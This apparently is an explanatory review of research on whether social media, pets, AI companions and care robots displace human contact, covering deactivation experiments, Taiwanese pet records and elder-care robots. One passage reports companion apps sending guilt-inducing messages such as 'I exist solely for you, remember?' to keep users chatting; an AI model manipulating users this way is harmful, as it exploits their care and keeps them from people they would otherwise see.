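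Wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD, a small effect, but between a quarter and two fifths of what psychological interventions such as therapy typically achieve. The treatment group's overall score for news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. They spent eight fewer minutes a day on news, with no clear increase in their use of newspapers, radio or television news. This resembles what Gentzkow found when television replaced newspapers. People had come to Facebook mostly for other reasons and had picked up the news while there.

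### What the phones recorded

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment about 20 times larger than the previous one, which did not have to rely on participants' own reports of how they spent their time. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the results show the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

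People who left Facebook scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested. Exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 gained most from leaving Facebook and women under 25 from leaving Instagram.

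More than a quarter of participants in the Facebook trial, and a quarter of those in the Instagram trial, let the researchers track their phones and provided usable data. Among them, people who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but reduced their total phone use by only nine minutes, because they spent the other three quarters of the freed time on other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. Even if people who left Facebook had spent all nine minutes with friends, the diversion ratio for time together in person would have been only about 0.24. The true figure is probably lower, since some of those minutes must have gone to television or sleep.

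This ceiling is imperfect because phone tracking misses Facebook use on a computer, and because some of the apps that gained time carry messages between friends, which are also human contact. Still, the phone records are better evidence than the answers from 2018, and they suggest that the earlier experiment overstated the return to offline life.

Allcott and colleagues also used the 2020 experiment to test the methods researchers had relied on before they could run trials. They estimated the effect of social media on emotional state by comparing heavy with light users, and then by following the same people over time. Both sets of estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The Pittsburgh studies used similar methods, so neither the original alarming findings nor their later reversal should carry as much weight as a randomised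 trial.

### Hall's tests of displacement

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, has argued for years that social media did not replace time with friends and family. Hall, Kearney and Xing tested this in two studies. In a national survey of 2,774 Americans, people who had taken up social media by 2009 had less direct social contact in 2011. They put little weight on this result, partly because they had found no such link in 2009 or 2010. They then questioned 116 people five times a day for five days, and found that browsing social media earlier in the day did not predict less face-to-face contact later. This is reasonable evidence against displacement within a day. But a five-day study could not detect a friendship that lapsed over two years, and the one long-run association did point towards displacement.

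A third test combined a deactivation experiment with time diaries. In *Where Does the Time Go?*, Hall, Johnson and Ross randomly assigned people to keep using social media or to give up Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Snapchat for one to four weeks. Each evening, participants divided their 16 waking hours among 19 activities. They had to account for every minute, so they could not report doing more of everything, as people can on a five-point scale.

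Participants used social media for 72 minutes a day when they were free to. Without it, they spent more time working, browsing the web, cooking and cleaning, looking after children or other relatives, driving, and sleeping during the day. They did not spend more time with friends and family. Among the 69 people who switched between using and avoiding social media during the study, work rose from 100 to 132 minutes a day and browsing from 27 to 33 when they avoided it. That implies a diversion ratio of very roughly 0.4 for work. Hall said in University of Kansas' *Study reveals how we spend our time during a social media fast* (2018) that social media replaces "stuff you feel neutral about or wouldn't enjoy doing anyway".

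The increase in childcare deserves more attention than it got. A child goes without a parent's attention while the parent is on Facebook, even though looking after children may be tiring enough that the parent welcomes the break. One mother said she spent much more time caring for her baby during the weeks without social media. A study that measures displacement only in time spent socialising would miss this loss to the child. Most of Hall's participants had no children, so the average increase is a poor guide to the size of the effect among parents.

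| Platform given up | People in the analysis | Minutes freed a day | Where the time went | How the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 60 | Solitary activities offline, including television; friends and family | Survey answers |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 37 | About three quarters to other apps | Phone tracking of a subgroup |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 20 | All to other apps | Phone tracking of a subgroup |
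| Four platforms, 2017 | 135 | About 72 | Work, web browsing, chores, childcare | Daily time diaries |

Hall's diaries and the 2018 Facebook experiment gave different results about friends and family, possibly because of Hall's sample size. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 1,200 people to detect a change of 0.16 SD reliably. Hall had 135, and although repeated diaries provide more information about each person, his study could easily have missed an effect that small. He also dropped 31 people who had failed to stay off social media. Those who remained in the groups that gave it up were probably more disciplined than average, which might explain some of the extra work and cleaning, though not the changes within the same person.

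Only a small part of the time people spent on Facebook seems to have come from time with friends and family. Hall and Liu reviewed the research in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (2022) and concluded that social media most likely displaces other media. Hall has also pointed out that face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia was falling steadily well before social media arrived (University of Kansas, *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says*, 2022). Social media therefore can't have started the decline, though it could have contributed to it later.

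All the deactivation experiments share a weakness that Hall and colleagues acknowledge. What people do when they stop using a medium may differ from what they gave up when they started. Someone who let a weekly phone call with a friend lapse in 2009 can't restore it by deactivating Facebook for a month in 2018, because the friend now fills that time with something else. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much contact Facebook displaced. Experiments that take AI assistants away for two weeks have the same problem, though old habits have had less time to disappear.

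### Paying for something you wish nobody had

Participants in the 2018 experiment gave apparently contradictory answers about what Facebook was worth to them. With the sample weighted to match Facebook's users, the median person wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks, yet about 80% of those who gave it up said that doing so had been good for them. They may have misjudged how much they would miss it, or quitting by oneself may be unpleasant in a way that quitting with others would not be.

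In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation on American college students, with real money at stake. They asked how much students valued access to TikTok or Instagram, first if everyone else kept it and then if other students at their university left. Finally, they asked how students would value a shutdown for everyone on campus, including themselves.

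According to the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, TikTok users would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access while everyone else had it, and $39 if fewer others on campus did. That drop is unsurprising, because any network is worth less to its users when fewer people are on it. More surprisingly, the same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus. The average rose to $43 when it included students who did not use TikTok.

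These amounts imply a ranking of three situations. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone has it is worth −$24. Being the only one without it is worth $55 less than that, or −$79. Each student stays on TikTok to avoid the third situation, so together they end up in the second, although they would prefer the first. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a collective trap. The usual way of valuing a product counts the $55 as a benefit, but for these users most of it reflects the harm of being left out.

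The figures come from students on their own campuses, who put a price on a situation few of them had experienced. Someone whose friends live abroad might give very different answers. But the finding helps to interpret the 2018 and 2020 experiments. Those experiments removed individuals from Facebook while nearly all their friends stayed on it, so they measured something closer to the move from the second situation to the third. This move slightly improved people's wellbeing, which makes it more plausible that a general shutdown would have improved it further.

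### Can a private chatbot be a trap?

Conversations with a companion such as Replika are private, so people who don't use one miss no shared jokes or invitations. A companion's replies also don't depend on how many other people have one. The fear of missing out that keeps students on TikTok should therefore be weak or absent with companions. If that fear were the only cause of a collective trap, private companions could not produce one.

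A product with no network of its own can also trap its users if they would otherwise have spent the time with each other. Suppose two friends each get 3 points from an hour together, 2 from an hour with an AI companion and 1 from an hour of television. If each knew the other was free, they would meet. But if each expects the other to be busy with a companion, each will choose a companion over television. Either friend would then lose 1 point by giving up their companion alone, because they would watch television instead. If both companions were removed, each friend would gain 1 point, because they would meet.

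If the two friends would have watched television in separate houses anyway, each would lose a point if the companions were removed, and neither would be trapped. Whether people are trapped therefore depends largely on the diversion ratio for human contact. When people gave up Facebook, most of the freed time went to things other than human contact, so the television case looks more common for the average user. The trap would be most likely among people who could easily have seen each other, such as students in the same hall of residence.

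Such a trap also needs enough users to form. About one in twenty American adults uses AI for company, so on any given evening most of a typical user's friends are not busy with a chatbot. Young people use companions more and depend more on a few friends being around, so a trap could form in some of their friendship groups long before it showed up nationally.

Researchers could test this by asking groups of friends who use companions the same questions that were asked about TikTok. They would ask what a companion is worth to each person when the others keep theirs, what it is worth when the others give theirs up, and whether the group would pay to lose them all. If a companion were worth less when the others gave theirs up, the reason would have to be that friends had become available, because the chatbot itself would work as before. The test would need a product that people use only for company,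 because a student who gives up ChatGPT while classmates keep it may fall behind in coursework and might want it banned for reasons unrelated to friendship.

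## Pets: whether care for an animal replaces care for people

Pets are the closest older parallel to AI companions, as non-humans that people give affection and care as well as time. *Furry Friends* (McConnell, Folmsbee and Aldstadt, 2025), a review of research on pets and wellbeing, reports that 66% of US households have pets and 39% have children. People have kept pets for long enough that any large shift of care away from other people should have left evidence.

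### Two views of what pets do

On the substitution view, lonely people turn to animals instead of people, and couples get a dog instead of having a child. On the complement view, pets add to human relationships and sometimes create new ones.

Loneliness seems to change how people see animals. In experiments by Nicholas Epley and colleagues in 2008, which McConnell and colleagues summarise, chronically lonely people saw alarm clocks and greyhounds as more thoughtful and considerate than other people did. So did people whom the researchers had made to feel lonely, for example with a film clip about someone stranded on a desert island. Neither group saw the clocks or dogs as more creative, so they were apparently looking for company. The experiments did not test whether lonely people then made less effort to see other people.

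Some owners rely mainly on animals for support. In *Dogs and cats as sources of companionship and emotional support*, a study of socially vulnerable owners, a pet was the top source of support for 90%. Only 68% mentioned friends, and 20% mentioned a romantic partner. These owners may have turned to a pet because they had few people in their lives, or they may have let friendships go because they had the pet.

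Allen McConnell and his colleagues tested the substitution view more directly in 2011. Owners in their study rated the support they got from a pet as highly as support from parents or siblings, and only best friends scored higher. The owners closest to their pets were no less close to people, though they should have been if pets were replacing people. Owners whose pets met more of their social needs were also less lonely and depressed, even after the researchers accounted for support from people. These results count against wholesale substitution, but warm people may be close to both pets and people, which could hide a trade-off in how each person divides their week between them.

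In another of the team's experiments, pet owners wrote about a time someone rejected them. Those who then drew a map felt worse afterwards, while those who wrote about a favourite pet recovered as well as those who wrote about a best friend. A pet can therefore provide some of the support a friend does, as both views would predict.

### Are owners less lonely?

*Pet ownership, loneliness, and social isolation* (Kretzler, König and Hajek, 2022) reviewed 24 observational studies. Studies from before the COVID-19 pandemic showed no overall link between having a pet and loneliness among adults, though one found that owners were lonelier. Studies from the pandemic mostly found that owners were less lonely. Lockdowns may explain the change, because time with a pet was unlikely to replace time with visitors when visits were not allowed.

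But Marti, Hediger and colleagues (2026), in *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health*, found no such benefit in a 2021 survey of 2,328 Swiss adults. Owners and non-owners did not differ in loneliness or in the support they got from people. Both measures were crude. The survey measured loneliness with one question about feeling isolated, and support by how often someone helped with household chores. A dog could lead its owner to talk with more people in the park without changing how often anyone helped with chores.

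These comparisons have the same selection problem as surveys of chatbot users, since lonely people may get a pet for company. Owners are also more likely to have a partner, which would make pets seem to reduce loneliness more than they do. *Dog Companionship and Loneliness in Community‐Dwelling Older Adults* shows how much the results can depend on statistical adjustments. Among 160 French people aged 75 and over, dog owners were about as lonely as those without dogs, but were less lonely once the researchers adjusted for health and living circumstances.

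Studies that follow new owners over time avoid some of this difficulty, and Marti and colleagues cite several in which getting a pet did not reduce loneliness. In one longitudinal study reviewed by Kretzler and colleagues, new dog owners felt less lonely in the past week, but their scores on a standard loneliness questionnaire did not improve. In *The Impact of Pets on Human Health and Psychological Well-Being* (2011), the psychologist Hal Herzog called the general "pet effect" an "unsubstantiated hypothesis", which still seems about right for loneliness.

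Pet owners may lose friends without feeling lonely, so even a reliable finding on loneliness would not show whether pets displace people. Social isolation is a better measure because it depends more on how much contact people have. Only two of the pre-pandemic adult studies in the review covered it, and both found less isolation among owners.

### Dogs and babies in Taiwan

In South Korea, dog strollers outsold baby strollers on the shopping site Gmarket in 2023. Fortune's *Sales of dog strollers outpace baby strollers* (2024) quotes the labour minister Kim Moon-soo complaining that young people "love their dogs and carry them around" instead of marrying and having children. In The Star's *Trading cries for barks* (2026), the economist Ming-Jen Lin repeats a Taiwanese joke that a stroller in Taipei's biggest park is more likely to hold a pet than a child. Such trends do not show that dogs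 replace babies, because many of the dog owners may never have intended to have children.

*Cats, Dogs, and Babies* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) linked Taiwan's pet register to tax and family records covering 23 million people from 2009 to 2020. Dog owners were about as likely to be parents as other people of the same age and sex (67% against 66%), and cat owners were slightly less likely (45% against 48%).

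After people got a dog, their chance of having a baby rose by about a third compared with people who got a dog later. The increase came from people who had no children yet, so getting a dog does not seem to keep people from having a first baby. People became much less likely to get a dog after a birth, which suggests that a baby does crowd out a new dog.

Chen and colleagues suggest that some couples use a dog as practice for a child, though they do not claim that the timing proves it. A couple planning a family might also get the dog first because it takes less preparation. In a May 2026 presentation, they reported that marriage rates among future dog owners had started rising before the dog arrived, which fits the second explanation. The records also end in 2020, so they cannot show whether dog owners end up with more children or just have them sooner.

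For stronger causal evidence, the researchers used one-off payments to new parents, which Taiwan's counties introduced or raised in different years. In the first year after an increase, the share of people registering a new dog rose by about 21%, from 0.33% to 0.40%, and the effect faded within a few years. The researchers conclude that dogs and children are economic complements, meaning that when one becomes cheaper, people want more of the other. They estimate that a 1% fall in the cost of a child raises new dog ownership by 1.32%.

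That estimate is doubtful. It assumes that a payment of NT$30,000 (about US$1,000) cuts the cost of a child by 16%, but 16% is the payment's share of one year's spending on a child. Over an 18-year childhood, the cut would be less than 1%, and each 1% cut would have to raise dog ownership by more than 20%, which is hard to believe. The payments also had only a small effect on births, and new parents in the same data got fewer dogs. Around the time of the payments, some counties may have encouraged people to register dogs they already had. The researchers ruled out a national registration drive in 2013 as the explanation, but local drives could have had a similar effect.

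The Taiwanese records don't support the claim that dogs replace babies. However, people became more likely to get a dog after a divorce or the death of a spouse or child, which suggests that pets sometimes take the place of someone who has died or left. This kind of replacement need not displace care for people, because the dog takes no time from someone who is already gone. It could still displace other contact if a widow stays in with the dog on evenings when she would otherwise have seen friends. The same applies to someone who starts talking to an AI companion after a bereavement.

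### What a dog does that a chatbot does not

Some pets bring their owners into contact with other people. *The Pet Factor* (Wood, Martin and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 2,692 people by telephone in Perth, San Diego, Portland and Nashville. About 86% of pet owners had got to know people in their neighbourhood since moving there, compared with 77% of people without pets. Through their pet, roughly half the owners had met neighbours, a quarter had made at least one friend, and fewer than one in five had met someone they could talk to about a worry.

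Outgoing people may be more likely to get dogs, and one of the study's authors worked at a pet nutrition centre. But one Portland man said his dog had made him "more social than is my inclination", and the differences between kinds of owner suggest how a dog might make its owner more social.

The odds of having met neighbours through a pet were five times as high for dog owners as for other pet owners. Among dog owners, they were three times as high for those who walked their dogs as for those who did not. Walking a dog takes its owner past the same people at the same hours, whatever the owner's mood. An owner who skips the walk may have to clean up after the dog, but a user can ignore a chatbot's suggestion to take a walk without any such consequence.

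Strangers can also see a dog, which gives them something to talk about with its owner. Rabbits and turtles had the same effect in parks, according to earlier experiments that Wood and colleagues cite. Someone typing to an AI companion looks busy, so strangers have no similar reason to start a conversation. Users do meet online, for instance in Reddit forums about Replika, so AI companions can lead to some human contact, though rarely with neighbors.

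A dog gives its owner a reason to ask for help, since someone has to feed it when the owner goes away. One Portland resident got to know the neighbours when they offered to look after the family's cats. Caring for a pet can also keep people at home. Marti and colleagues cite a study in which pet owners took part in social, recreational and cultural activities less often. An AI companion has no such needs. Its user can go away for a month without arranging care for it, so it gives them no reason to ask a neighbour for help.

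A chatbot has none of the three features that seem to make a dog a supplement, so any benefit to its user's relationships with people would have to come from the conversation itself. An indoor cat may be a better comparison. *Temporal patterns of owner-pet relationship, stress, and loneliness during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that cat owners' social loneliness was similar to other people's during lockdown but higher once society reopened. Lonelier people may prefer cats, so this is only weak evidence that a pet at home can make it easier to stay in.

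### Care for a companion that asks for it

Users of AI companions give care as well as receive it. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) distinguishes two motives that bind people to a companion. Attachment leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, and caregiving leads them to offer it when someone else seems upset or vulnerable. Most discussion of AI companions concerns attachment.

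De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, compares pets, people and AI companions on seven features that he expects to strengthen these motives. He credits pets with five: they respond, are available, seem to have an inner life, do not judge, and prompt people to care for them. AI companions have all five and also seem to empathise and affirm the user's feelings. His list omits whether the relationship leads to contact with other people, which is where dogs do best.

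His evidence of attachment is fairly strong. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn it more than any other technology they used, though less than a pet.

The evidence of caregiving is weaker. De Freitas and his colleagues found that five major companion apps used emotional pressure when users tried to say goodbye. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In experiments with the general public, such messages kept people chatting longer. People may have stayed because they felt responsible for the companion, but curiosity, politeness or annoyance could have had the same effect.

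De Freitas proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that users who feel responsible for an AI companion will withdraw more from other people because they will give it care that someone else would have received. This assumes that people have a limited amount of care to give, which research on pets only partly supports. The pet owners McConnell studied could be close to both animals and people, but new parents in Taiwan got fewer dogs, presumably because a baby left them little time or energy for one.

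Reassuring an AI companion takes far less effort than raising a baby, so most users should have plenty of care left for their friends. The timing of the companion's demands is more worrying. A dog that wants a walk gets its owner out of the house, but a companion that sends a guilt-inducing message when the user says goodbye keeps them in the chat, perhaps while a friend is waiting.

De Freitas thinks older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after may be especially vulnerable to such appeals. They may also have the most to gain from looking after something, which is part of the case for robotic pets. They might otherwise have looked after a neighbour or a real dog, or nobody at all.

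### Who gains from the care

Dogs benefit from the care people give them. McConnell and colleagues cite a study of newly arrived shelter dogs in which petting and grooming lowered the dogs' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, within three days. Another study found that touch and eye contact between dogs and their owners raised oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in both. If an owner spends an hour with a dog instead of with a friend, the dog's gain offsets some of the friend's loss. Comforting an AI companion benefits only the user if the companion feels nothing.

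Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* that companies would soon be able to build systems that seemed conscious, although he saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious. He feared that people would come to believe these systems had feelings, campaign for their rights, and neglect ties to other people and more pressing moral causes. He wanted companies to avoid designs that give the impression of consciousness.

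Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or capable of pursuing their own goals in a morally significant way. They did not claim this of any existing system. They recommended that companies start assessing their systems and preparing policies, because it could be a serious mistake either to neglect beings that can suffer or to spend resources on things that cannot.

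Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics and a co-author of that paper, thinks both dangers are real. Scientists can look for signs of pain in an animal's behaviour, such as nursing a wound. A chatbot has learned from human writing how people express their feelings, so its claim to be lonely is poor evidence that it is. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch also points out that different computers may process successive replies in a conversation. Even if something in the system could feel, it might not be the character the user is trying to comfort.

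Users' impressions are also weak evidence of whether a companion has feelings. If Epley's results carry over to chatbots, lonely people are the most likely to believe that it does, and they also have the strongest reasons to want it to.

The possibility that AI systems have interests is a weak reason to spend an evening consoling one, because their developers can protect any such interests more directly. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is hard to defend whether or not AI systems can feel. Either the app is faking a need to get care, or its maker has built a companion that suffers whenever its user leaves.

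## Companion robots and chatbots in the care of older people

In the cases so far, people mostly chose for themselves how to divide their time between other people and a screen or an animal. An older person who depends on care has less say in this. A daughter who hears that her mother chats to a robot every morning may ring less often. A nursing home may decide that a resident with a robotic seal on her lap can wait for a visit from staff. The mother and the resident would lose human contact without choosing to, so the important question is how relatives and staff use their time once a machine is keeping someone company.

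Supporters of care robots often claim that the robots both improve older people's wellbeing and save staff time. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review from 2023, calls this the double-benefit argument. The two benefits can conflict, because the time a robot saves may be time staff would have spent talking to residents.

### A robotic seal in Australian dementia care

PARO is a robot modelled on a baby harp seal, and it weighs about as much as a newborn. It moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes seal-like noises when someone strokes it or speaks to it. The 2023 review lists seven studies in which PARO improved some aspect of wellbeing. But a person usually led the sessions in earlier studies, so some of the benefit may have come from that person's company.

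For *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes around Brisbane and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, 138 residents each spent 15 minutes alone with PARO, the robotic seal, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents had the same sessions with a PARO whose robotic features were switched off. The other 137 participants, in nine homes, received their usual care.

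Residents looked at the working seal a good deal more than at the switched-off one (a difference of 0.61 SD) and talked to it slightly more (0.29 SD). Switching the seal on made no clear difference to mood or agitation. On video, residents with the working seal were slightly less agitated than those receiving usual care (0.12 SD), but no less agitated than those with the switched-off seal. Care staff's ratings showed no difference between the groups, though many staff did not complete the forms. Some of the appeal was novelty, as residents showed much more pleasure with PARO than under usual care in the first week (0.78 SD), but the gap had shrunk to 0.35 SD by the tenth.

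The sessions probably displaced very little human contact (a diversion ratio close to zero), because Moyle and colleagues describe residents as mostly sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep at other times. There was no sign of a positive spillover, since residents were no more likely to use the working seal to engage with other people than the switched-off one. A live dog might have led to more contact, but these sessions were designed to be solitary.

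The trial's outcomes did not include how much attention staff gave residents, so it cannot show whether staff would visit less if a home kept a PARO seal permanently. Moyle and colleagues advise against using PARO to replace staff time. They suggest using it when staff are busy elsewhere, and add that a soft toy may be enough when money is short.

Money spent on a robot also has an opportunity cost. PARO sold for 400,000 yen in Japan, or about $3,800, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). At the average Japanese care worker's pay of 965 yen an hour in 2017, the same money would pay for about 415 hours of work, or more than 1,600 15-minute visits. A care home that bought a soft toy instead could spend nearly all of that money on staff, if it could find workers to hire.

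### Staff time in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes often cannot hire enough staff. Care work has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the labour market as a whole, and the government has subsidised care robots partly for that reason. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these, 26% had at least one robot.

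Nursing homes that buy robots may be better run in other ways, so Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies between prefectures to estimate the effect of the robots themselves. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots per nursing home and others planned none, apparently for reasons unrelated to the local supply of workers. The researchers estimate that having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, and made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

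The extra staff may not have meant more care, because the whole increase came from non-regular employees, who are often temporary or part-time, and the survey did not record anyone's hours. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A simple comparison found only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots, and a subsidy of at most 100,000 yen per robot seems unlikely to lead a home to hire a dozen extra people. Whatever its true size, the effect has little to do with companionship, since most of the robots were bed monitors or lifting aids and only about 24 of the homes had a robot meant for communication.

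*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, an earlier paper by three members of the team (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston), comes closer to showing how staff spent their time. They tracked the same homes over time and found that when robots did a larger share of certain tasks, care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, but those with robots that helped residents move about had more falls. The managers who bought robots may have been improving care in other ways at the same time.

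James Wright, an anthropologist, saw nearly the opposite during seven months at a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, which had 80 residents and 37 care staff. The home tried out PARO, a lifting robot called Hug, and Pepper, a humanoid robot that led recreation. In *Robots vs Migrants?* (2019), Wright concluded that the robots gave staff more to do, took some of the skill out of care work and raised costs. He told Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that staff had to clean, store, update and move the machines, and that this work tended to displace talking and building relationships with residents.

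More than 80% of the care workers reported back pain, but they rejected the lifting robot Hug, partly because they felt it was disrespectful to move a person "like a piece of luggage". According to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the director decided after six-week trials that none of the three robots had saved enough time. The home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, and the staff were glad to give up the vacuuming.

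Pepper does not seem to have become much more independent since. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes a Pepper robot leading an exercise class beside a human handler who did the same movements. If the handler has to be there, the robot saves no staff time.

These accounts conflict partly because the researchers studied different robots. A bed monitor can save a night worker some trips to check on sleeping residents, whereas Pepper takes over an exercise class, one of the more sociable parts of the job. The accounts may also agree more than they seem to. If robots need tending, homes that have them would need more workers, as Eggleston and colleagues found, although that would not explain why keeping staff became easier. Sakura is only one home, and six weeks may be too short for staff to get used to a machine. Counting the minutes staff spend talking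 to each resident before and after a robot arrives would settle much of the disagreement.

Japan is also a favourable place for robots to free up staff time for residents. The homes in the survey are non-profit by law, charge regulated prices and struggle to recruit, so a manager who saves an hour of staff time has good reason to use it for residents or an unfilled shift. A for-profit home with plenty of applicants might reduce staff hours instead.

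### Company at home in New York and South Korea

An older person living at home may see no staff, so any contact a robot displaces is more likely to be with relatives and friends. ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics, starts conversations, suggests activities, gives reminders and can place video calls. Hoodline (2026) reports that the New York State Office for the Aging has put about 750 of them in people's homes, and that active users interact with the robot 37 times a day for a total of 23 minutes. Each interaction therefore averages under 40 seconds, much shorter than a family visit or most phone calls.

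The agency and the company advertise a "95% reduction in loneliness". *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which Intuition Robotics employees co-wrote, traces the figure to 107 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days. There was no control group. The figure appears to mean that 95% of them said they felt less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95%.

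Broadbent and colleagues also report a survey of 173 users in the United States and Canada, again with no control group. Eighty per cent said they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. The survey probably overstates ElliQ's benefits, because respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. The robot also asked the questions, and some users may have answered favourably out of politeness.

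The 56% figure is the paper's closest measure of human contact, and it reflects only users' opinions. Broadbent and colleagues do not report how many visits or calls users received from relatives. Intuition Robotics logs how people use ElliQ, so it could presumably count the video calls they make through it, but the logs would not show whether relatives had stopped visiting in person.

The South Korean government subsidises digital technology in the care of older people to make up for a shortage of workers, according to *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*. One widely used product is Hyodol, a doll that looks and talks like a young grandchild. It asks about the user's mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep every day and sends the answers to their guardians and a local welfare centre. Some users knit clothes for it or tuck it in at night.

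*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users of the robot in areas with little access to medical care. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. After about six months, their average loneliness score, on a scale of 20 to 80, had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3, and the number at high risk of depression had fallen from 92 to 51.

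This study also had no control group, and other things could explain the improvement. The users were also getting home care visits and video interviews about their mental health. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, when people in the countryside may get out more. Jung and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their measures covered depression, loneliness, medication and opinions of the robot, but not visits or calls from family.

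*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, from 2026, describes a better-designed study that compared 30 older people living alone who had an AI care robot with 30 who did not. Over two months, the robot group improved more in loneliness, depression and social isolation. The isolation result is the most relevant to displacement, but some isolation scales also measure how people feel about their contacts, so a better score does not necessarily mean more visits. In another study in the review, some groups of Hyodol users became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

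### What relatives do when other help arrives

Economists have long studied how families adjust to paid care, and their results offer some guidance on robots. Two well-known studies looked at whether help from adult children reduces the use of paid care. *Informal care and health care use of older adults* (Van Houtven and Norton, 2004) found that such help led older Americans to use less home health care and enter nursing homes later. Bonsang (2009), using European data, found that children's help replaced paid help around the house, though less so as parents became more disabled, and did not replace nursing care. Families and paid workers can therefore replace each other when a task is simple enough for either to do.

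The reverse question is whether relatives do less when a robot or other help arrives. They may not cut back much. When an American experiment in the 1980s offered frail older people extra home care at public expense, families reduced their own help only slightly (Pezzin, Kemper and Reschovsky, 1996).

It is unclear whether company counts as a simple task. It takes no training, which suggests that a machine could easily replace it, but a mother who wants to hear from her son will not be satisfied by just anyone who can talk. Part of a typical phone call does consist of simple tasks, such as checking that she has eaten and taken her pills. Hyodol asks about these every day and reports the answers. The economics of care therefore predicts that relatives will call less often mainly to check on someone, but will keep visiting for the pleasure of seeing each other.

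Relatives often keep older people company while helping them with practical tasks. A son who drives over to sort out his mother's pills may stay for tea, and if a robot handles the pills, he has one less reason to come. A robot's effect on visits also depends on why relatives make them. A daughter who visits because she worries that her mother is lonely may visit less once her mother seems happier, even if her mother would much rather see her than talk to a robot. Relatives who visit because they enjoy it have no such reason to stop.

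A robot could also help relatives continue caring for longer. Danely studied families in Japan, some of whom had cared for a frail parent around the clock for years. If a robot keeps the parent occupied for an hour while an exhausted carer sleeps, the carer provides an hour less care that day but may be able to continue for another year. A trial lasting only a few weeks could measure the lost hour but would be too short to show whether the carer continued for longer.

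Researchers could test these predictions by giving companions to a random half of a group of older people and asking the relatives of everyone in the group to keep a diary of visits and calls. They could also switch off the reports to relatives for some users. If calls fell only among families who received the reports, the companion would be replacing calls made to check on the older person rather than calls made to keep them company.

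### Toys that talk

Parents of young children have a similar choice when a toy can hold a child's attention. Research on simpler toys may hint at the effects of AI toys. Sosa (2016) recorded 26 parents at home playing with babies aged 10 to 16 months. Parents spoke about 40 words a minute when the toys lit up and talked, compared with 56 for traditional toys such as blocks and 67 for books, a difference that a time diary would have missed.

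Those toys could not hold a conversation. An AI toy that answers a child's questions might leave the parent with even less to say, or it might prompt new questions for the child to take to the parent. The effect should also depend on when the child plays with it. A toy that entertains a child while a parent cooks may replace little more than a cartoon, but one that takes over the bedtime story replaces a parent's full attention. A trial would need recordings of how much parents and children talk, as well as a record of their hours together.

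### When the alternative is nobody

The best-known ethical objection to robots in elder care comes from Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argue that almost every task in caring for older people also meets social and emotional needs, and that robots cannot meet those needs. The Sparrows expect that even if robots took over only the practical jobs, financial pressure would lead care providers to cut human contact. They also think it unethical to try to replace real social interaction with an imitation.

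The Sparrows' prediction about human contact has mixed support so far. Staff numbers did not fall in the Japanese figures, and the Tokyo care home described by the World Economic Forum had not reduced its personnel costs or working hours. But Wright's fieldwork suggests that human contact can decrease even when staff numbers stay the same. The financial pressure the Sparrows had in mind would also be stronger in a country where care homes run for profit and can hire easily.

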